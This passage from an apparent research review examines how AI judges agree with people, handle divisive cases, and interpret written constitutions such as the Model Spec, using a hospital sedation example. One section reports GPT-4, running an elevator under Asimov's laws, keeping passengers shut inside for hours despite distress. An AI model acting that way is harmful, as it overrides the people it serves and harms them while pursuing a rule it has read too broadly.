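### High agreement where the standard is clear

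Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers to questions, most of them about documents. Three experts and each model scored every answer as wrong, partly right or right by comparing it with a correct reference answer. To reach the top tier, a model's scores first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the experts' average. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly. So the researchers also compared the model's average kappa with the experts to the experts' kappa with one another:

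$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{experts}}}{\sigma_{\text{experts}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{experts}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{experts}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of experts, and the mean was 0.80. A model passed if its $z$ was above −1, and 27 of the 54 models passed. Four models agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed with one another.

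This is good evidence that models can replace people at checking answers against a key. But the task can't have been very demanding, because the prompt included the right answer and a model with only 12 billion parameters was among those that passed. The experts also had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial phase before taking part, which probably screened out anyone who read the instructions differently. The equivalent task on the ward would be checking whether a nurse's note agrees with the patient's chart.

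In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their judge more room for interpretation. They consulted psychologists and wrote a code of conduct to keep chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment. Its rules forbid, for example, flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each chatbot reply broke a given rule. Six people then labeled 90 of the replies with the same rubric, two people to each reply. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

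The rubric accounts for some of this agreement, because it defines flattery in advance for both the judge and the people. Agreement was lower in a second study with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. People again agreed well with each other (kappa 0.73), but Claude's kappa with them was 0.65, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.59 and GPT-5.4's was 0.44. Claude did worst on the rules against flattery and against deferring to users who are wrong, agreeing with people only 70% of the time on each. Each figure is based on 40 comparisons, so the true rates could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, both rules require a judge to decide how much praise or agreement is too much, which a rubric can't fully specify.

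Huang and colleagues also reworded some of the users' messages without changing their meaning. The verdict on the chatbot's reply changed in 21.9% of comparisons. Some of these changes must come from the chatbots, which wrote new replies to the reworded messages. For flattery, though, the verdict changed in only 11.1%. A judge's verdicts on a rule can therefore be quite stable and still often differ from people's.

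### When people are split

People disagree on many cases in ordinary preference data, but published datasets often merge their votes into one label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes for two large collections of paired chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better for 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

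More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings fit the request, so the annotators faced a small case of reward ambiguity.

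The researchers then asked an AI judge to compare the responses, with the option of calling a tie. This is how often it named a winner:

| How people voted on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| People disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| People disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

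The judge named a winner less often when people found the two responses equally good, so it could recognize ties to some extent. But on MultiPref, it named a winner just as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, except on the pairs people disagreed on most.

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases, and the refusal in 18%. In a separate benchmark of real requests, the researchers found six unclear ones where one chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked that response down in five. Six cases are too few to show a pattern, but a system trained on such verdicts would learn not to ask for clarification.

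Most of these disagreements were about style. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected weightier ones from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, public controversies and open scientific questions. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which the most popular answer got at most 70% of the votes. They then gave five models the same questions in different roles. A model answering a question directly could say that it was debatable. A model acting as judge read two short arguments, one for each side, and either compared them, with a tie allowed, or scored each one separately from 0 to 10. Equal scores counted as neutral. GPT-4o stayed neutral this often:

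| Type of question | Answering directly | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 97% | 22% | 19% |
| Public controversies | 94% | 18% | 23% |
| Moral dilemmas | 84% | 39% | 34% |
| Open scientific questions | 80% | 2% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 70B was neutral in 94% of its direct answers on public controversies but in 0.3% of its comparisons. So a developer can't assume that a model that gives balanced answers will also be a balanced judge.

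These figures probably overstate how often the judges took sides, because a judge can find one argument better written without agreeing with it. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the judges often rewarded good reasoning whichever side it supported, which by itself would favor each side about equally over many questions. But the judges also regularly leaned toward certain answers, such as saving the larger number of people in moral dilemmas and answering "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence. All five models are now old, and newer ones may call more ties.

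Disputes over what a word covers are closer to the ward problem of whether "happy" applies to a sedated man. American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a term. In a case about an in-ground trampoline, a federal judge asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a damaged GPS system is a car "accessory". An earlier study had asked 1,338 native speakers about the same scenarios. The researchers gave them to 15 models in nine wordings, for example changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement.

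Small changes in wording could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and only for some models in some wordings. The comparison was a little unfair, since people could answer "can't decide" and the models had to choose. Fourteen of the models were open-weight and the other was GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence about the best current judges. But a developer can easily repeat the test on any judge by asking each query in several wordings. If the verdict changes with the wording, it can't be relied on to represent what people think.

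### Whether a judge's uncertainty shows where people disagree

A judge that picks a winner too often could still be useful if it were less confident on cases that divide people, because the probabilities it gives to its possible answers would then show which cases to treat with care. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether judges' probabilities reflect this division in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. For each case, they measured the spread of the judge's probabilities and the spread of people's votes. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two across cases, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put the cases in the same order.

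GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated only weakly with disagreement among people. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. On HelpSteer2, where people rated single responses on several qualities, it was 0.36 for correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness, and close to zero for complexity and verbosity. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's uncertainty to find divisive cases would therefore miss many of them.

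Asking the judge to reason first makes this problem worse. When GPT-4o explained its choice before ranking two responses from MT-Bench, the average spread of its probabilities fell from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clamping the probabilities, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI, prevents extreme labels but can't restore information about which cases were close. Losing that information makes it harder to have the judge answer only when it is confident.

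### How the choice of cases changes the rate

Researchers often report one agreement rate for a whole dataset, which mixes clear cases with borderline ones. If a share $b$ of the cases are borderline, the overall rate is

$$A = (1-b)\,A_{\text{clear}} + b\,A_{\text{borderline}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge matches people on 92% of clear cases and 55% of borderline ones. If a tenth of the cases in a random sample of patients are borderline, the overall match rate is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 55 = 88.3%. But a system that queries the judge only where its candidate rewards disagree can send it mostly borderline cases. If four fifths of the queries are borderline, the same judge's match rate is 0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 55 = 62.4%. With two equally common answers, kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.25.

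A developer who chooses a judge by its overall rate can pick the one that does worse on the system's queries. For example, a second judge might match people on 88% of clear cases and 75% of borderline ones. It would score 86.7% on the random sample, slightly worse than the first judge, but 77.6% on the system's queries, about 15 points better.

Reporting the borderline cases separately helps only if there are enough of them. A random sample of 200 patients would contain about 20, and a rate of 55% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Collecting human answers for 200 cases drawn from the system's own queries would cost the same, but about 160 of those cases would be borderline and the margin would shrink to 8 points.

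Published tests often exclude borderline cases. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o picked the better response on MT-Bench up to 87% of the time, but they counted only comparisons on which the human votes were unanimous, which excluded 38% of the total. That was reasonable for their purpose of finding the best way to read a judge's probabilities, but the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o matches people when people disagree with each other.

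*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the selection of cases affects agreement, though it measures agreement among AI judges rather than between judges and people. The researchers gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of responses, and any two models agreed on the better response 74.0% of the time on average. When the researchers selected the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the models had taken the minority side, average agreement fell to 49.8%.

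This result follows from simple counting. If 21 models split 14 to 7, two chosen at random agree 53% of the time, and if they split 11 to 10, the figure is 48%. Any set of cases selected in this way will give a figure in that range, however good the models are. Selecting queries by disagreement among candidate rewards is less direct, and it will also turn up cases that people find easy, such as whether to sedate a healthy patient. The judge should do well on those, so for many systems fewer than four fifths of the queries may be borderline.

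To find out what the models disagreed about, Cao and colleagues also asked each model to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. On the disputed pairs, the models agreed on the winner only half of the time but on the attributes 84.3% of the time. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 cases that had divided the models, agreeing on the winner 57.6% of the time and on a few selected attributes 92.8% of the time. For example, nearly everyone might agree that one workout plan was more specific and the other more insightful, and still disagree about which was better.

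On the ward, a judge and a nurse could likewise agree that the sedated man is free of pain and unable to talk to his family, but disagree about which matters more. This suggests asking the judge to describe the outcome and letting people decide how much each part counts. To test this, the researchers kept each model's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from labeled examples. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. Some of the labels came from AI systems or benchmarks, so the increase doesn't measure agreement with people alone.

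Agreement on attributes is high on average but lower for some attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. If a judge assesses an attribute wrongly, weighting the attributes better won't correct the error.

### Which people the judge matches

Human labels depend partly on whom the researchers hire. In the MultiPref dataset, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Because each group agreed internally, these pairs are probably easier than average, so the groups may well conflict more often on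 the rest.

Jha then tested three open-weight judges, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The largest gap was for a Qwen model, which matched the crowd's label on 53.8% of pairs and the experts' on 46.9%. Jha suggests that these models may have learned the crowd's preferences from their own training labels, but had no data to test this. A hospital that uses an AI judge to represent its nurses' view could therefore get something closer to an average crowd worker's.

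The way Jha asked the question had even larger effects. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24 to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. Changing one judge's answer format from a short structured record to a bare number left its verdict the same on only 47.2% of pairs. A judge's agreement figures therefore apply only to the exact prompt and answer format that produced them.

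When Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by how often people preferred their responses, the crowd and the experts produced the same ranking, because most of the differences between the two groups canceled out over thousands of pairs. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which of a few chatbots is best, but it helps much less when a system needs the answer to one particular query, because a wrong answer can eliminate the right candidate reward.

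### What to aim for when people are split

A judge may match people at a low rate on borderline cases because people disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of informed people would rather see the dying patient awake and in some pain, and 40% would rather see him sedated. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A judge that matched individual people 55% of the time on such cases would be doing slightly better than another person. If nearly everyone agreed about the case, 55% would be a serious failure. To interpret the rate, a developer needs to know how divided people are and what the judge should do when they are divided.

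The simplest target is the majority's answer. A judge that always prefers the waking patient matches a random person 60% of the time. If a share $p$ of people hold the majority view, such a judge matches a random person with probability $p$, while two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lower. So a judge can be "better than human" on divisive cases by always siding with the majority. By this standard, the judge in *Diverging Preferences* made no mistake by naming winners on divisive pairs, as long as it chose the majority's. The drawback, as with other pooled labels, is that the judge's answers don't show the minority's view.

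A judge can also aim to match the whole distribution of people's answers, in this case 60–40. Percent agreement is a bad measure of this. A judge that drew its verdicts at random in exactly those proportions would match a random person only 52% of the time, while one that always gave the majority answer would match 60% of the time. A better measure is the distance between the judge's distribution and people's. With two options, this can be the difference between the shares, so a judge that reports 90% for the waking patient, compared with people's 60%, is off by 0.3.

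Judges' distributions differ noticeably from people's, but some methods bring them closer. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's helpfulness scores with people's ratings, using a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.218 when they used only the model's most likely score and 0.188 when they used the probabilities it gave to all the scores. The same change helped little on MT-Bench comparisons. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, judges that scored the two arguments separately came closer to people's distributions than judges that compared them directly.

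The reward model must then preserve the spread, which an ordinary one does not. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts two numbers for each response $A$, an average reward $\mu_A$ and a variance $\sigma_A^2$ that reflects how much people differ:

$$r_A \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A, \sigma_A^2)$$

A pair is likely to be divisive when the average rewards are close and the spreads are wide, so the researchers ranked pairs by

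$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight tuned on separate data and a low value signals a divisive pair. On MultiPref, this ranked a strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a settled one 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary reward model managed 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The new model was just as accurate at predicting which response people preferred. It is a real improvement, but it would still miss many divisive cases.

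The judge can also report that there is no settled answer, which differs from calling a tie. If the judge calls a tie between the waking patient and the sedated one, the care assistant learns that both outcomes are equally good and may choose whichever is easier, probably sedation. If the judge reports that people are divided, the hospital can have the assistant ask the patient or his family. A judge's instructions should therefore offer both options. In an initial test of direct answers, Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral unless the prompt listed neutrality as a choice.

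A judge that never gave a verdict would always be right about divisive cases, so this target requires measuring how often the judge declines both when people are split and when they agree. No study described here offered the judge a separate "no settled answer" option, but ties are a rough substitute. On MultiPref, the judge tested by Zhang and colleagues called a tie on 26.2% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 26.9% of those on which they agreed, so its ties did not help identify disagreement.

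The judge should not always stay neutral when people disagree. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of whether drinking alcohol is legal, which depends on the country. A developer may want a definite answer that fits local law. Similarly, if a hospital has a sedation policy that its nurses have agreed to follow, the judge should apply it even if the public is divided.

### When human answers are too noisy to be a standard

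Using any of the three targets means assuming that people's recorded answers show what they think, which is doubtful in some datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and found only 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but annotators also get tired, miss mistakes and click the wrong button. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements on MultiPref and 24% on HelpSteer2, often because the errors were hard to spot.

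Noise in people's answers limits how often any judge can match them. Suppose every question on the ward has a right answer, each nurse gives it with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. If two nurses agree on 62% of questions, then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.62$, so $q$ is about 0.745. Even a perfect judge would match an individual nurse only about 74.5% of the time. The majority answer of five nurses would be right on about 89% of questions, so a developer can get a much more accurate standard for comparing judges by paying for more answers to fewer questions.

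However, two nurses would also agree 62% of the time if neither ever made a mistake and they held different views. Asking more nurses would then measure the split more accurately but wouldn't reveal a right answer. To tell the two situations apart, the developer can ask the same nurses the same questions again a few weeks later. Each nurse will match her own earlier answers only 62% of the time if the disagreement is all noise, but nearly every time if it is all difference of opinion. The developer can't distinguish these possibilities using a dataset with one answer per person, however many people it includes.

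The remedy for noise also depends on the question. Public usage determines the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", so it helps to ask more people. The standard for whether the sedated man is doing well is the nurses' considered answer, so a few careful nurses are more useful than a hundred who glance at a summary.

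## What a written constitution settles and what it leaves to the judge

Nobody can ask the nurses about every patient, but the nurses could write down what they mean by a patient doing well and have an AI judge apply it. This is the hope behind a *constitution*, a written statement of principles for the judge. People write the principles once, and the judge can then answer any number of queries. Constitutional AI used only 16 principles. Outsiders can also read a constitution and object to it, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate labels.

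All of this depends on the principles settling the queries. In a borderline case, the judge has to decide what a principle means before applying it, and that decision may be the choice between candidate rewards that the nurses were supposed to make.

### Words with several meanings and words with vague boundaries

Courts have long had this problem, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses legal philosophy to analyze it in AI systems. Some words have several meanings. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of two people arguing about banks when one means savings banks and the other means riverbanks. Their argument ends as soon as each says which kind they mean. Other words have one meaning but a vague boundary. H. L. A. Hart pointed out that general words have clear central examples and a fringe of cases where nobody can be certain whether the word applies. A man of six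 foot eight is clearly tall, but people disagree about a man of five foot eleven.

One principle adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution contains both kinds of word. It requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Suppose the sedated man on the ward is stable, and the care assistant advises the nurse to halve his sedative tonight. A judge could reasonably read "conservative" in two ways. If it takes the everyday meaning, wary of change, it will find that the advice breaks the principle, because the man is stable and his pain may return. But doctors also call a treatment conservative when it intervenes as little as possible, and a judge that uses this meaning will approve the advice because the man would get less of a drug.

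The word "caution" has a vague boundary. Cutting the dose by 5% is clearly cautious and stopping it at once is clearly not, but halving it could be judged cautious or incautious.

The hospital can fix "conservative" by adding one sentence to specify the intended meaning. Defining "caution" helps less, because the definition will also contain vague words. If caution means avoiding serious risks, the judge still has to decide which risks are serious. A judge with the wrong meaning of "conservative" will be confidently wrong about every case in which a doctor proposes less treatment, while a judge with a slightly different threshold for "caution" will be wrong only about cases near that threshold.

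### Five judges and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges disagree about what such principles require. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, each an instruction for choosing between two responses, and rewrote them as rules for a single response. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then read real conversations between people and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot had complied with each rule, answering only yes or no. The models judged 1,000 conversations under all the rules and 5,000 under the five most contested ones.

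For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations. One required the response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count. If five judges are unanimous on half of the cases and split four to one on the rest, two judges picked at random still agree 80% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured *entropy*, which takes account of how evenly the judges split:

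$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

Here $C$ is the rule, $s$ is the conversation, and $P(y)$ is the share of judges who gave verdict $y$. Entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. Entropy for the rule about equality averaged 0.81, so the judges were divided on nearly every conversation, and often closely.

Much of this disagreement is probably about relevance. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet, a good reply won't mention equality, and it's unclear whether that breaks a rule that says a response must clearly recognize a right to equality. The judges could answer only yes or no, so each had to treat silence as either following the rule or breaking it. In support of this explanation, when a single Qwen model applied twelve different methods of interpretation, its verdicts on the equality rule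 hardly changed. The disagreement among the five models therefore seems to come from different fixed assumptions. A judge asked to choose the better of two spreadsheet answers might never need those assumptions. Still, any long constitution has many principles that don't bear on a given case, and the judge has to decide which ones do.

The researchers also tested how judges read a rule when given no instruction on interpretation. They compared this default with a *narrow* instruction, to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and a *broad* one, to serve the purpose even if that meant departing from the words. Where the two instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the judge's default. All five models favored the broad reading on average, but this varied by rule, and most models read a rule against toxicity, racism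 and sexism more narrowly.

A broad reading of a rule can go well beyond what its author intended. For example, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, so GPT-4 closed the doors and kept them inside. It kept the doors closed even when the researchers said that sixteen hours had passed and one passenger was crying.

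### Three stronger judges and the Model Spec

These five judges were fairly small, and their rules were a sentence long. A stronger judge with a more detailed document might do better. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's whole Model Spec to three then-frontier models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model reasoned about each of 5,000 chatbot responses and labeled it compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The responses answered deliberately hard requests, which the researchers had generated to force a trade-off between two values.

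Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%, so chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. The reported *Fleiss' kappa*, the version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because everything in it was correct. Claude judged it non-compliant because deliberately leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both judges used "accurate" in the same basic sense but disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate.

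In another case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. The judges disagreed about which Model Spec principle should take priority. Gemini approved of the refusal because the spec lets a model push back like a conscientious employee, while Claude objected because it lets users transform their own text.

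The researchers checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the principles, not to carelessness, but they did not have people judge the same responses. If experts on the Model Spec would also reach a kappa of about 0.42 on these requests, the judges did as well as anyone could expect.

Disagreement on this scale can change a study's conclusions. On the requests where OpenAI's models behaved most differently, the researchers found that all five models broke the Model Spec 9.7% of the time if two of the three judges had to object to a response, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough.

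Some principles conflict so directly that no reading can satisfy both. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for situations in which two rules could not both be followed. For example, one rule is that a model transforming a text should leave alone anything the user didn't ask to change, and another is that code should run. If a user asks for explanatory comments on a faulty program and wants only code back, the model must either break the first rule by fixing the fault or break the second by returning code that doesn't run. The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority to resolve conflicts, but these two rules have the same rank.

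The search found 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. It may have missed others, but direct contradictions look rare compared with the disagreements among the three judges. Removing the contradictions would leave the judge with most of its discretion.

### Telling judges how to read a rule

Courts limit discretion with rules of interpretation, and He and colleagues adapted twelve of these as instructions for their five judges. Besides the narrow and broad methods, they included *negative implication*, which treats a list as complete, so anything not on it falls outside the rule. *Surplus meaning* assumes that every word adds something, and *harmonization* looks for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible. The table shows average entropy for the five most contested rules:

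| The response must... | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) |
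| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Nearly every method reduced disagreement, but no method worked best for all five rules. The broad method did well on the rule about assumptions about the user but slightly increased disagreement on the one about human control. This makes sense, because judges that all look for a rule's purpose can still come up with different purposes. A method can also create disagreement where the judges had been unanimous. On the rule about humanity's benefit, most methods raised average disagreement in those conversations by more than they lowered it in the rest.

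Even the best method left a lot of disagreement. Its entropy of 0.55 is what five judges would produce if they split four to one on three quarters of the conversations and agreed on the rest. A hospital would also have to find out which method suits each of its rules. If it chose the method with the lowest entropy, it still would not know whether the judges had read the rule correctly.

### Rewriting the rules

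The other remedy is to change the text. He and colleagues took the five rules on which a single Qwen judge's verdicts depended most on the method of interpretation, and had a smaller model rewrite them. In the more successful approach, they trained this model by reinforcement learning with the following reward for a rewritten rule $c'$:

$$r(c') = (1-\beta)\,\big(1 - \overline{D}_{c'}\big) + \beta\,\big(1 - \text{edit}(c, c')\big)$$

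Here $\overline{D}_{c'}$ is the average entropy across the twelve methods, $\text{edit}(c,c')$ is the share of characters that changed from the original rule $c$, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The reward is highest when a small edit makes the verdict the same under every method. These were the best rewrites that most human reviewers accepted as keeping the rule's meaning:

| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
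|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone torture or cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property | not infringe anyone's privacy or property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and religion | contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
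| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.41 means that one of the twelve methods typically differs from the other eleven. After the rewriting, disagreement on the rule about threats to humanity was about what it would be if a single method differed from the rest in one conversation out of twelve.

The first three rewrites show how such a large improvement is possible. Each turns a duty to do something into a ban on doing something. A pasta recipe does not oppose torture, so whether it satisfies the original rule can depend on the method of interpretation. It doesn't promote torture either, so it satisfies the new rule under any method. The change is sensible for a recipe, but it could matter a great deal on the ward. Suppose the care assistant writes a handover note that mentions, without comment, that staff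 tied a confused patient to his bed. The original rule arguably requires the assistant to object, but the rewritten one does not.

The researchers noticed this kind of shift between opposing torture and merely not endorsing it. They asked seven people to rate each rewrite from −1 (a significant change in meaning) to 1 (mostly the same meaning). The rewritten torture rule averaged 0.43, so most accepted it but some did not. But the reviewers saw only the two texts, and a change like this is easier to notice in a case such as the handover note.

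It also isn't clear that rewriting would make different judges agree. The researchers measured the improvement with one model applying twelve methods. The five models were already unanimous about torture in 76% of conversations and about freedom of thought in 79%. They disagreed most on the equality rule, but the single model's verdicts on it were so stable that the researchers had no reason to rewrite it.

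### When judges agree on the wrong reading

Both remedies are meant to make judges agree, but judges can agree on a reading that the rule's author did not intend. Suppose ten judges apply the principle about conservative judgment. Six use the medical meaning, which the nurses intended, and four use the everyday one. The entropy is 0.97. Someone at the hospital then adds a note that "conservative" means wary of change. All ten judges now agree and the entropy drops to 0, but on cases where the two meanings conflict, the share of correct verdicts falls from 60% to 0%.

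The reward for rewriting would not detect this. Entropy measures only whether verdicts match, so a rule that every response breaks scores as well as a perfect rule. The penalty for edits counts characters, so inserting "not" reverses a rule but incurs very little penalty.

In the other approach to rewriting, the researchers prompted a model to revise each rule repeatedly, showed it three conversations that had caused disagreement, and told it to keep the rule's core intent. The rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity came to require every response to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. It is easy to agree on whether a response contains a song, but the seven reviewers gave this rewrite an average score of −0.86. A stronger model would probably avoid such an absurd result, but a subtler change of meaning would be harder for reviewers to spot. He and colleagues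 acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

Judges can also settle on an unintended reading on their own. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge chatbots against the Model Spec as it stood in 2025. Under one principle, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers think the judges followed the principle's narrow wording and missed its spirit, whereas the five smaller judges leaned toward broad readings. But perhaps OpenAI did want models to avoid detailed emergency instructions. Only the people who wrote the principle can say what they intended, and more agreement among judges wouldn't reveal it.

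The main measure in SpecEval has a similar weakness. It checks whether a company's model satisfies the company's own document, with a model from the same company as the judge. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. If a model misreads a principle the same way when it writes a response and when it judges one, it gets a high score for following its own misreading. Xie and colleagues similarly point out that looking for disagreement between models won't reveal a contradiction if every model happens to resolve it the same way.

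A hospital can test whether the judge reads a principle as intended by having the nurses who wrote it decide some borderline cases and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. The hospital could also add the nurses' decisions to the constitution.

### Adding decided cases

Courts in common-law countries have for centuries filled in vague rules with *precedents*, earlier decisions that later judges follow. Caputo proposes the same for AI constitutions. People would choose principles, a language model would generate cases where it is unclear how each one applies, and people would decide the cases and explain their decisions. An AI system would then have both the wording of each principle and examples of how to apply it.

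Suppose the nurses decide two cases under the principle about conservative judgment. They approve of slowly withdrawing a drug that a stable patient may no longer need, and they disapprove of giving a restless patient a second sedative. The first decision shows that by "conservative" they don't mean "wary of change". The second doesn't help identify their meaning, because someone wary of change would also refuse the sedative. A precedent is a query with its answer written down in advance, so it helps only if the possible readings of the principle give different answers to it.

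Constitutions don't always include difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 revision have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in such cases. Easy examples are still useful for checking that a judge understands the basic idea, but they don't narrow its discretion on borderline cases.

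Locating a vague boundary takes many more precedents than choosing between a word's meanings, where one well-chosen case can rule out a meaning. Caution depends on the size of the cut in the dose, the patient's pain, his prognosis and what his family wants. If only the size of the cut mattered, a few cases could locate the boundary quite well, because each case in the middle of the uncertain range would halve it. But with ten levels for each of the four factors, there are 10,000 combinations, and the judge has to extrapolate to nearly all of them.

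Extrapolating from precedents can go wrong because they are a small set of labeled examples, and several candidate rewards can fit them all. Caputo recounts Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to do as he does. The boy can't tell whether it matters which hand his father uses or whether he puts the hat under his seat. The principle rules out some of the odd candidates, and the precedents show what the principle means, so the two are more useful together than either is alone.

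Caputo's essay builds on a University of Washington project that collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which features of each question mattered, such as the user's age. A language model then produced variations on the cases for members of the public to judge. Caputo points out that this method only covers features the experts thought of, and that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from the collected cases. When Caputo wrote the essay, the project had not yet used its cases to train a language model, and the combination of precedents and principles was untested.

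In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe, two researchers at OpenAI, tried something more limited when they measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 test prompts with help from AI models and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses using the whole Model Spec. To take the guesswork out of each case, they also gave it a short rubric for each prompt. In one test, a developer has told the model to respond only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku is acceptable.

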